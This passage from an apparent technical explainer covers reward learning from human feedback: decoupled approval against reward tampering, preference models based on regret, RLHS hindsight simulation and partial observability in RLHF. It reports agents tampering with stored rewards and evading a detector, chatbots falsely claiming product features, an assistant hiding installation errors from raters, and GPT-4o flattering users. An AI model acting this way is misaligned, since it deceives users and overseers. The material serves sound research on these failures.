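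If the overseer rated each action before the agent took it, the agent would have to wait every time. Decoupled approval avoids this wait. In each state, the algorithm draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent takes one and the overseer rates the other. The algorithm uses the rating to adjust the probability of the rated action. If the agent chooses Send or Check with equal probability, the four combinations of taken and rated actions are equally likely. As before, a positive update makes Send more likely.

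| Action taken | Action rated | Recorded rating | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send | Send | 24 | +12 |
| Send | Check | 27 | −13.5 |
| Check | Send | 4 | +2 |
| Check | Check | 7 | −3.5 |
| Average | | | −0.75 |

Without decoupling, only the first and fourth rows can occur, and their average is +4.25, towards Send. With decoupling, the average is −0.75, the same as the true ratings of 4 and 7 would give. The extra 20 points are as likely to go to Check as to Send, so they cancel on average, as a baseline does.

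The proof assumes that the fault adds the same amount whichever action the overseer is rating. If Sending inflated only the ratings of Send, the recorded rating in the second row would be 7, and the average update would be +1.75, towards Send. Uesato and colleagues think their assumption is too strong for many real situations. They suspect the method could still work if the agent rarely chooses actions that inflate their own ratings.

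The experiment used a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The world stores each rating as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can move. An episode counts as tampering if the recorded rating ever differs from the true one by more than 10.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with rewards the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |
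| Ordinary, with rewards stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The 6 per cent in the first row comes from an agent that gains nothing by moving the blocks, and decoupled policy gradients did no worse. The penalty failed because the agent learned to tamper in ways the detector missed, much as the loan agents got past their monitor. The approval agents without decoupling tampered when they came across the blocks on the way to the apples, but didn't go looking for the blocks. This fits Shah's argument that a myopic agent won't seek out situations where the ratings are wrong. The size of the drop from 78 per cent is harder to interpret, because these agents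 also learned from a different signal, approvals from a network that the team had trained on the true rewards.

Decoupling requires the overseer to forecast, because the overseer often has to rate an action that the agent never takes, so there may be no result to wait for. Uesato and colleagues accept that this could make rating harder for people, but a network did the rating in their experiments. In the MONA experiments and Heath's, the ratings came from language models, calculated values or classifiers. Because no people did the rating, these tests can't show whether a person who imagines a persuasive novel will be persuaded by it, or whether people can forecast well enough to train a capable agent.

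Uesato and colleagues expect people to find it easier to rate larger decisions, such as where a robot should go, than individual motor commands. But one large decision can set off a long series of smaller actions, some of which may alter the rating, so larger steps would make it more likely that a single step contains the whole hack.

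## What people's comparisons of behaviour measure

In RLHF, the meaning of the reward model's numbers depends on what people judge when they compare two pieces of behaviour. If they judge only the rewards they can see, the learning algorithm still has to work out the long-term effects. If their judgements already include the long-term effects, an algorithm that adds up the numbers may count those effects more than once.

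### Fitting a reward function to comparisons

Christiano and colleagues treat the reward as a hidden quantity that explains people's choices. Each clip, or segment, σ is a short sequence of states and actions. Write Σr̂(σ) for the sum of the rewards that the reward model predicts for its steps. The probability that a person prefers segment σ₁ to segment σ₂ is then

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp(Σr̂(σ₁)) / [exp(Σr̂(σ₁)) + exp(Σr̂(σ₂))]

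This is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for estimating scores from pairwise comparisons. The chance that a segment is preferred depends only on the difference between the two sums. A difference of 0 gives each segment an even chance, a difference of 1 gives the better segment a 73 per cent chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

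Training adjusts the reward model to make people's answers as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave the person's answer. If the person calls the segments equally good, the loss gives each half the weight. Christiano and colleagues also assume a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one segment is obviously better.

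The formula assumes that people prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards, known as its partial return. Papers still make this assumption, including *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025). But some of the original results suggest that people consider more than the rewards within a segment. On a few tasks, agents trained on human comparisons did better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues thought the comparisons might have provided a better-shaped reward, giving credit for progress before the true reward arrives.

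### Two steps towards the goal or two steps away

Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. One segment shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual formula gives each an even chance of being preferred, although most people would presumably prefer the first.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how far a segment departs from the best available behaviour. They call this departure regret. When actions have certain outcomes and γ = 1, it is

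regret(σ) = V\*(start) − [Σr(σ) + V\*(end)]

V\*(start) is the return that the best policy would earn from the segment's first state. The bracket contains what the agent earned during the segment and what the best policy could still earn from its last state. Regret is therefore the return that the agent gave up. In the example, V\*(start) is −5:

Towards the goal: −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0

Away from the goal: −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4

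The regret model replaces the partial return in the Bradley–Terry formula with the negative of the regret. It gives a 98 per cent probability that a person will prefer the segment that approaches the goal.

If nothing is random and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, the state values don't affect the comparison, and the partial return and regret models agree. They can disagree when segments stop early or start in different states. Knox and colleagues describe one segment in which a car speeds towards a brick wall but the segment ends just before the crash, and another in which a car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because it leaves out the crash, but the second has the lower regret.

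When outcomes are random, the formula above can rate a lucky action as better than the best policy. In the email example, V\*(start) is 7, so a Send that gets the +10 reply has a regret of 7 − 10 = −3, while the best policy has a regret of 0. For random environments, Knox and colleagues therefore add up V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over the segment's steps. Each term is the negative of the action's advantage under the best policy, so Send has a regret of 3 whatever the reply.

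*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) keeps the first formula as a separate model, but reverses its sign and calls it the change in expected return. The table compares Send with Check under all three models. Each cell gives the scores for Send and Check, and the option that people should usually prefer if the model is right. For regret, a lower score is better.

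| What the Send segment shows | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email goes out, no reply yet | 0, −1: Send | −3, 0: Check | 3, 0: Check |
| A good reply arrives | 10, 7: Send | +3, 0: Send | 3, 0: Check |
| A bad reply arrives | −2, 7: Check | −9, 0: Check | 3, 0: Check |

Partial return leaves out what happens after the segment ends. The change in expected return includes the prospects at the end of the segment, but it also counts a lucky reply in favour of Sending. Only regret measures the consequence of the choice itself, and it is the hardest for people to judge because they have to recognise good decisions even when they turn out badly. Knox and colleagues accept that people will be worse at this in fields they know little about. They suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how they are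 asked.

### What unlimited comparisons could reveal

A designer might also want to know which kind of comparison is more useful. Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if an unlimited number of comparisons that follow the model would always lead to a reward function with the same best policies as the true reward function.

They prove that the regret model is identifiable. A segment has zero regret if every action in it is optimal, and positive regret otherwise. Once people have compared all possible segments, the top-ranked ones are exactly those made up of optimal actions. These segments show which actions are optimal in each state, which determines the optimal policies. Any reward function that reproduces the comparisons must rank the same segments at the top.

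Partial return does not always allow this. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The agent should take the risk if the prize is 11 and play safe if it is 9. But a person who always prefers the higher partial return will rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases. Occasional mistakes would help, because people would make fewer of them when the difference in reward was larger, so the error rate would reveal the size of the prize.

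Episodes of varying length cause another problem, even when people make mistakes. If an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, it should hurry. If the designer adds 2 to every reward, the agent gains 1 point per step and should never reach the goal. But adding 2 raises the totals of any two segments of equal length by the same amount, so the comparisons stay the same. If each segment is a single step, the comparisons also contain no information about the discount factor, although the best policy may depend on it.

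These proofs assume that people follow one model or the other exactly. They give designers a reason to hope that people's preferences are based on regret, but whether they are is an empirical question.

### Comparing routes for a delivery van

Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, and taught them to drive a delivery van on a 10×10 grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. It also lost 1 or 2 points per move, depending on the road surface, gained 1 for a coin and lost 1 for a roadblock. The instructions expressed these rewards in dollars. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. The team removed people who scored poorly on a test of the rules or who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

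| Model | Average loss on held-out comparisons |
|---|---|
| Even chance for every pair | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicted the answers better than partial return, though neither model predicted them well. Its loss of 0.57 corresponds to a typical probability of about 57 per cent for the answer a person gave, compared with 54 per cent for partial return and 50 per cent for guessing. A more direct test used only pairs whose partial returns differed by the same amount. People still tended to prefer the route that improved the van's position more, so the rewards within each segment did not fully explain their choices.

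The team also used the comparisons to train reward functions. With small training sets, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With large ones, both models always produced it. The test was lenient on the partial return model, because the team had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help it. Without that batch, the partial return model did worse than driving at random.

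Because the van always went where the driver sent it, regret and the change in expected return were identical in this study. The results therefore show that people consider where a segment leads, but they don't show whether people would still prefer a good decision that had an unlucky outcome. The participants had learned the rewards and practised the task, so they probably judged the van's prospects better than a newcomer would.

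### Changing the answers by changing the question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether designers can influence what people judge, again using delivery routes. When the screen showed each route's partial return or regret, people's answers moved towards the model based on that quantity, although nobody told them to use the numbers. This experiment had 39 to 43 people in each group. Teaching people to calculate one of the two quantities also moved their answers towards the matching model, in an experiment with ten people per group.

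Designers who use RLHF usually don't know the true reward, so they can't teach people to calculate with it. The team therefore trained new groups on the delivery task and then asked them to compare routes in a spaceship task with different rewards. Training in partial return carried over to the new task, but training in regret did not. People trained in regret reported more difficulty focusing, and the team suspects that the calculations had tired them. They also had less room to improve, because untrained people's answers already fitted regret fairly well.

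In the simplest experiment, the team changed only the question, with nine people per group. Compared with asking which path people preferred, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards partial return, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect.

The team then added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so that a good decision could turn out badly. Neither of the two new wordings moved answers significantly towards its intended model. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to encourage people to judge the change in expected return, but it significantly moved their answers towards regret. The experiment had ten people per group, which is too few to settle how people treat luck.

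After people were trained in partial return on the original delivery task, their answers followed the partial return model more closely, but the reward functions learned from those answers performed worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model's inability to identify the true reward. They also suggest deliberately collecting both partial return and regret preferences. In the case of a lottery, for example, partial return shows that winning is better than losing, while regret shows that buying a ticket was a bad decision.

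### An advantage mistaken for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if people's preferences follow regret but engineers assume partial return. In either case, the software fits one number to each step so that the sums explain people's answers. If their preferences follow regret, those numbers are the advantages A\*(s, a). A "reward model" for the email agent would then give Check 0 and Send −3. These numbers are ratings of actions that already include the effect of the likely replies.

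Adding up exact advantages does no harm, because the best action in each state still has an advantage of zero, the highest possible value. The agent may learn faster, as with other forms of reward shaping. In 100 small grid environments, Q-learning needed less experience with fitted advantages than with the true rewards. But an agent that chose the action with the highest fitted advantage, without any reinforcement learning, did better still.

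Comparisons between segments of equal length don't determine where zero lies. Suppose the email agent can also Reread its draft, which loses 1 point for the delay and changes nothing else. The true advantages are 0 for Check, −1 for Reread, −3 for Send, and 0 for Waiting for the reply. If the fitted numbers are all 2 points too high, they become 2 for Check, 1 for Reread, −1 for Send and 2 for Wait. An agent that picks the highest number still Checks. An agent that maximises the sum of the numbers with γ = 1 can earn 4 by Checking and Waiting, but it earns another point each time it Rereads first, so it Rereads forever and never sends the email.

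Numbers that are too low have the opposite effect. Suppose the agent can also Delete the draft, which ends the episode with a return of 0 and so has an advantage of −7. If all the numbers are 8 points too low, Checking and then Waiting totals −16 and Deleting totals −15, so an agent that adds up the numbers will Delete the draft.

Engineers can reduce the problem by adding steps with a reward of 0 after the end of an episode and including them in the segments that people compare. This helps set the zero point. In experiments by Knox and colleagues, it moved the highest number in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

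The rest depends on loops, which are segments that end in the state where they began. If any loop has a positive total, an agent that adds up the numbers has a reason never to finish, and if every loop has a negative total, it has a reason to finish early. In a preprint of the same paper, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of agent in 1,080 runs on small grids. The agents' performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the loop totals correctly predicted which would do better. The mistake was therefore usually harmless in these environments. But the comparisons came from a program that followed the regret model, so the runs don't show how often the mistake would be harmless with people.

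### Rewarding a state for its prospects

A reward model can also confuse a state's reward with its value. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like the taste, or may dislike it and want to be healthy. An assistant that assumes the first will cook more vegetables, when it could have looked for healthier ice cream. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, define the confusion as training on

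r̂(s) = (1 − β)·r(s) + β·V\*(s)

apart from a constant and a change of scale. Here β measures how much of the value has entered the reward, from just above 0 to 1. The agent's true aim is the highest average reward per step, so V\* measures how much better than average its future rewards will be from each state.

Their example has three states. The agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0, where each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability. It then reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the goal, which has a large reward, and then back to the common state.

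Suppose the goal is worth 20 points and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in 15. A round trip takes 17 steps on average and earns 19 points, or about 1.1 per step. Now suppose a reward model gives the intermediate state 2 points because it leads to the goal. A round trip then appears to earn 22 points, or about 1.3 per step, while staying in the intermediate state appears to earn 2 per step. The agent stays there forever and actually loses 1 point per step, the worst possible result. This happens whenever β exceeds about 0.13. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed amount of confusion, however small, has this effect if the goal's reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

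They also show how ordinary reward learning can produce the confusion. Suppose people compare single steps from the same state and prefer the step that leads to better prospects. If the reward model can only assign rewards to states, and the comparisons link all the states, the fitted reward of each state will be its value plus a constant.

This is consistent with the finding that advantages are harmless, even though people consider the future in both cases. An advantage includes the value of the next state but subtracts the value of the present one. If the agent stays in the intermediate state, the two values cancel, leaving an advantage of about −2.1 (the −1 it earns minus the 1.1 it could have averaged). A reward for states alone can't include this subtraction, so the agent collects the state's value again at every step. Adding up an overseer's approvals without Ngo's correction fails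 for the same reason.

Marklund and colleagues find a similar pattern in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that learns from professional transcripts to value short periods in which a patient resists a compulsion. A cured patient would stop coming, so the therapist might keep encouraging short periods of resistance and never build up to a cure.

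Their theorems cover only the three-state example, and they expect their exact definition to be too strict for real reward models. They suggest looking for environments where the agent can't often visit states with high reward but can easily stay in promising states with little reward.

### Praise and scolding during training

Researchers had met the same problem with people who praise or scold an agent while it acts. If a learning algorithm treats praise as reward, the agent may repeat a loop of actions to collect more of it. TAMER, an early framework for learning from live feedback, avoids this by predicting how the trainer will rate each action and choosing the one with the highest predicted rating, without adding up later ratings. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, note that feedback used this way can be interpreted as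 an estimate of Q\*.

But TAMER assumes that the trainer will always rate the same action the same way. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The dog's moves were fixed in advance. In the first two rounds, each person saw either a bad dog that walked through the green squares, an alright dog that took a detour around them, or a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. People rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50.

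| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average rating of the first step of the detour |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People praised the step when it improved on what the dog had done before, and criticised it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore model feedback as the advantage over the agent's current policy, A^π. Suppose the email agent has a third option, Skim, with an action value of 5. If the agent always Sends, which is worth 4, Skimming has an advantage of +1. Once the agent always Checks, which is worth 7, its advantage is −2. A trainer who follows this model will praise Skimming at first and criticise it later. Praise for Checking will also fade as Checking becomes normal.

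The ratings don't fit this model exactly. The alright dog did what it had done before, so its advantage over its own policy was about 0, yet it got the lowest average rating. Regret against the best policy could explain the low rating but not the praise for the bad dog, because the detour was equally far from the best route in every group. People may use both standards, or they may have lost patience with a dog that failed to improve.

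COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, replaces the advantage estimate in a policy gradient method with the trainer's feedback. If the feedback equals the advantage, the policy improves until no small change would help. The trainer can then praise a learned action less over time without doing harm, because an action that gets no feedback keeps its probability. TAMER would treat the same lack of feedback as a lower rating, and the team found that this could make a robot unlearn what it had been taught. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH also converges under advantage feedback.

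Live feedback also arrives late, typically 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event, so COACH assigns it to an earlier action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which combined COACH with neural networks, used a delay of one step, or just over a second. In that time, a trainer has seen the action but little of what follows, so a rating that reflects long-term effects must still depend on the trainer's prediction of them.

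### Reading preferences directly as advantages

If comparisons reveal advantages, an engineer can skip the reward model and train the policy on them directly. This uses a link between advantages and probabilities. Suppose the objective includes a bonus for keeping the policy random, with a weight of 1. The best policy then chooses each action with probability

π\*(a|s) = exp(A\*(s, a))

where the advantage also takes the bonus into account. In the email example, Check and Send still differ by 3 points, so the agent Checks about 95 per cent of the time and Sends about 5 per cent. The logarithms of these probabilities also differ by 3. A policy of this kind therefore already contains the advantages, and an engineer can put sums of log π(a|s) into the Bradley–Terry formula where the rewards used to be. Training then makes the actions in preferred segments more likely, relative to those in rejected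 ones.

Contrastive preference learning, which Hejna and colleagues derived from the regret model in 2023, works this way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that it avoids estimating new state values every time the reward function changes. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also predicts preferences from the probability the policy gives to each whole sequence of actions. In *From r to Q\** (2024), Rafailov and colleagues apply a related idea to language models, interpreting the models' scores for the possible next pieces of text as action values.

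These methods don't pass later rewards back to earlier actions, so the people making the comparisons have to forecast long-term effects and take them into account. This saves the algorithm work, but a policy trained on old comparisons, like one trained on fixed approvals, won't adapt when the replies change. An agent with a reward for the replies could adapt, which is one reason Knox and colleagues still see a use for learning reward functions.

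## What RLHF rates when the behaviour is a written reply

People who train chatbots usually rate a reply before anyone has acted on it. If the reply is a draft email, the rater reads the draft but never learns how the recipient responded. The score does cover consequences within the reply, since the later words are consequences of the earlier ones, but it reflects the user's decisions and their results only to the extent that the rater predicts them.

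### One prompt, one reply, one score

The best-known example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contracted labelers ranked sets of four to nine replies to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs. The team used the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a reward model r(x, y) to these pairs, where r(x, y) is the score of a reply y to a prompt x. Since comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scores, the team set it so that the labelers' own example replies scored 0 on average.

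OpenAI calls the reinforcement learning stage a "bandit" environment, after the slot machine. The software presents a customer's prompt, the language model writes a reply, the reward model scores it and the episode ends. No user answers, so there is no next state that could bring a later reward. The main part of the objective is

r(x, y) − β·log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that model, which discourages strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. OpenAI set β to 0.02. If training makes a word five times as likely as it was before, the model loses 0.02·log 5, or about 0.03 points, each time it writes that word there.

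*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents RLHF for language models in this form, including the limit on drifting from a reference model.

### Consequences inside the reply

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The training algorithm treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state. It receives the reward model's score at the last token. OpenAI applied no discount, so the score counts as much for the first token as for the last.

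Suppose a customer asks whether a contract lets them cancel without a fee, and the reply can begin with "Yes" or "The". After "Yes", the model invents a clause three times out of four, for a score of 1, and otherwise finds a real exception, for a score of 5. After "The", it quotes the actual clause and scores 4. The action value of "Yes" is therefore ¾·1 + ¼·5 = 2, and the action value of "The" is 4. Training favours "The" because of the sentences that follow it. InstructGPT's training algorithm used a second network to predict the final score from an unfinished reply, much as temporal-difference learning predicts future reward from a state.

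But the return includes only rewards up to the end of the reply. If the customer believes the invented clause, cancels and has to pay the fee, the return doesn't include that fee. The fee can affect training only through labelers who notice that the clause is invented or suspect what it might lead to.

Knox and colleagues would not count each token as a separate action, since nothing outside the model happens between one token and the next. They call choosing one token at a time an artificial constraint that makes the enormous set of possible replies manageable to search. On their reading, the whole reply is one action, the person is the environment, and the next state begins when the person writes back. It implies that InstructGPT and similar systems make three assumptions: people compare segments one step long, the reward doesn't depend on the next state, and the discount factor between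 turns is 0.

Knox and colleagues object that many of these systems hold long conversations, so a discount factor of 0 needs a justification, and they find none. The comparisons can't justify that choice because single-step segments contain no information about the discount factor.

They offer another interpretation of the same software. If labelers judge by regret, the fitted number is the reply's advantage, which already includes the prospects for the rest of the conversation, so choosing the reply with the highest number is right for any discount factor. Which interpretation fits depends on how the labelers judged the replies.

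### What the labelers had to predict

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, describes something close to the second interpretation. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he writes that in the simplest plausible strategies for alignment, people evaluate a model's actions by "how much we expect to like their consequences". Training then makes highly rated actions more common. This is foresight rating of actions. Christiano also expects simple versions to run into difficulties, partly because consequences are hard to evaluate.

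To measure harm in InstructGPT's replies, OpenAI first asked labelers whether a reply was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Labelers instead answered narrower questions, many of them about the text itself, such as whether it contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. They still had to judge whether the reply gave harmful advice, which is hard to do without imagining someone following it.

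The instructions for the final evaluations asked for both kinds of judgement. Labelers had to consider which of two replies was more likely to harm the user, but in borderline cases they were mainly to ask which reply they would rather receive from a customer assistant. They put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when rating the training data, and did the reverse in the final evaluations. Labelers had rarely written the prompts themselves, and OpenAI notes that they could misread what a user intended. InstructGPT's scores therefore partly reflect predictions by people who knew little about the user's situation and never found out whether they were right.

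### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that when a chatbot is trained on immediate ratings, this reliance on forecasts adds errors and also rewards the chatbot for making people optimistic, whether or not the optimism is justified. Advice is useful because of what people do with it, so a rater who hasn't seen the results has to rate the advice by the results they expect, and the advice itself influences that expectation.

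The argument compares two averages of the user's utility U, which is the total benefit from what the user does after the conversation:

foresight value = the average of U according to what the person believes after the conversation

hindsight value = the average of U according to a model of the world that has not read the conversation

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, gains 1 from buying one that has it and loses 1 from buying one that doesn't. A cheap television has a 20 per cent chance of having 8K, so buying it is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. If the chatbot's false assurance leads the customer to think the chance is 90 per cent, the purchase appears to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8. The hindsight value is still −0.6, because the chatbot's reply doesn't change the television.

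Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), adds a step before the rating. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, and a language model then simulates the result. The rater chooses between two conversations only after seeing this result. The rater gets either all the information about it ("oracle hindsight") or a limited part, such as whether the purchased item meets the requirement ("partial hindsight").

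The team tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Each case had three options, each with a price and eight features, some marked as unspecified. The chatbot could see the full list, while the customer had to ask. The team collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B usually simulated both the customer and the world.

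In the shopping task, a customer who bought nothing had a utility of 0, and one who bought an item without the required feature had a utility of −1. Otherwise, the utility was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. In one case, two televisions, priced at $1,438 and $1,860, had 8K resolution. Buying the first gave a utility of 1, and buying the second gave about 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended a third television for $1,010, claiming that it had 8K resolution, although its listing gave no resolution. The simulated customer bought it. After training with partial hindsight, the chatbot recommended the $1,438 television.

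The next table gives the averages for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1. PPO trains the chatbot on a reward model's scores, the method used for InstructGPT, while DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains it on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

| Training | Satisfaction | Real utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
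| PPO, partial hindsight simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight simulated by the larger model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

No purchase can have a utility below −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed. They were almost perfectly satisfied when they bought it. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in the restaurant and course tasks, where training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction and lowered utility.

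Training Llama-3-8B only on shopping conversations also affected its average score on a set of tests for made-up information. The score was 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after RLHS.

The team then asked 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO on simulated feedback. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement and had the option to return it. Afterwards, everyone rated the service again.

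| Measure | Immediate ratings | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before seeing the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after seeing the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost the same at first, and from that rating alone the team would have judged the worse one slightly better. The people in this study only tested the chatbots, but in a separate check the simulated rater picked the same shop as most human participants in all ten scenarios.

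### Simulated results are forecasts too

RLHS replaces the rater's forecast with a computer simulation. Liang and colleagues accept that the simulation can be wrong, but argue that its errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so the chatbot has no incentive to try to influence them. When the chatbot's own, weaker model ran the simulation, the average utility was still positive, which gives their argument some support.

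However, a chatbot can exploit an error without being able to change it. Suppose the simulator wrongly assumes that every television from a certain maker has 8K resolution. The error is the same for honest and dishonest chatbots, but training will reward whichever steers customers to that maker.

The shopping task was also easy to simulate. Whether a television has 8K resolution is settled before the conversation starts, so the simulation only has to look it up. A rater with the product list could have marked the false claim down before anyone bought anything. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the benefit of giving raters a missing fact than for the benefit of waiting. The effects of advice about a career or an illness can't be looked up in a list, and Liang and colleagues expect that such cases will need simulations that adapt to the situation over time.

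One of the paper's examples shows what partial hindsight leaves out. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, one for $770 and one for $950. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 model. The customer bought it and found that the racks were adjustable. The purchase had a utility of 770/950, or about 0.81, because the consequence of a purchase depends on what else the customer could have bought. The rater saw only what happened after the purchase, which didn't reveal the cheaper option.

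The team also proves that longer hindsight brings a rater's choices closer to those of someone who sees the whole future. If the rater sees N further steps, the rewards beyond them can shift the comparison by at most

γᴺ⁺¹·(highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 points for a rater who sees no further steps and less than 0.05 for one who sees 50. The proof assumes that what the rater sees is accurate, so the limit isn't guaranteed if the simulation is bad.

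### Raters who see only part of the work

The customer who believed the chatbot was missing a fact about the present as well as the future. Raters are often in this position when an assistant uses software or reads websites that they don't see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF learns in such cases. The rater in its model sees only some observations, forms a belief about what probably happened, and prefers the run with the higher expected return under that belief. The training software treats these preferences as if the rater had seen everything, so it trains the assistant to make its work look as good as possible to the rater.

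In their main example, an assistant installs graphics software on a user's computer, and the rater reads the log. The assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages. A failed installation then leaves the same empty log as no attempt.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with an error message −4, a failure with the message hidden −6, and no attempt 0. An attempt succeeds half the time, and success looks the same in the log whether or not the agent hides errors. When the log is empty, the rater has to guess how likely a hidden failure is. If the rater puts this chance at ¼, an empty log appears to be worth ¼·(−6) = −1.5, and hiding errors appears to be worth ½·6 + ½·(−1.5) = 2.25.

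| Option | True average | Apparent average, rater suspects ¼ | Apparent average, rater suspects ¾ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try, with errors shown | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Try, with errors hidden | 0 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Don't try | 0 | −1.5 | −4.5 |

RLHF teaches the assistant to hide its errors unless the rater is suspicious enough. With these numbers, the assistant learns to show them when the rater suspects a hidden failure more than two times out of three.

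Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation. The assistant makes the rater overestimate its work by more, on average, than the best policy would, and looks better as a result. A suspicious rater can also cause problems. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log, so a suspicious rater assumes that the assistant never tried. The assistant then learns to print a long report that the user would rather not read. They call this overjustification. The assistant reduces the rater's underestimate of its work but does worse by the user's real standards. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

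The team assumes that the same situation always produces the same observation. They prove that if RLHF settles on a policy that looks best but isn't, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, the learned policy must show at least one of these two faults. Luck can have the same effect as failure. In another of their examples, the assistant hides bad luck and gives up some real value to reveal good luck.

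Lang and colleagues tested whether RLHF works better when the training software accounts for what the rater can see, using simulated raters in four versions of the installation examples. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A version that modelled the rater's beliefs found it in three of the four, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. The method needs an accurate description of the rater's beliefs, which differ from person to person. Even with an accurate description, comparisons may not contain enough information. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so no comparison can reveal how much the user dislikes the suppression in that case.

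Liang and colleagues distinguish their problem from Lang and colleagues' because the user in the latter makes no decisions after the interaction. The distinction is clear in theory but less so in the shopping task, where false claims about a present fact caused the bad decisions.

### Thumbs up for flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The document describes a training loop like InstructGPT's, in which the model answers a prompt and the answer's rating makes similar answers more or less likely. The rating combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

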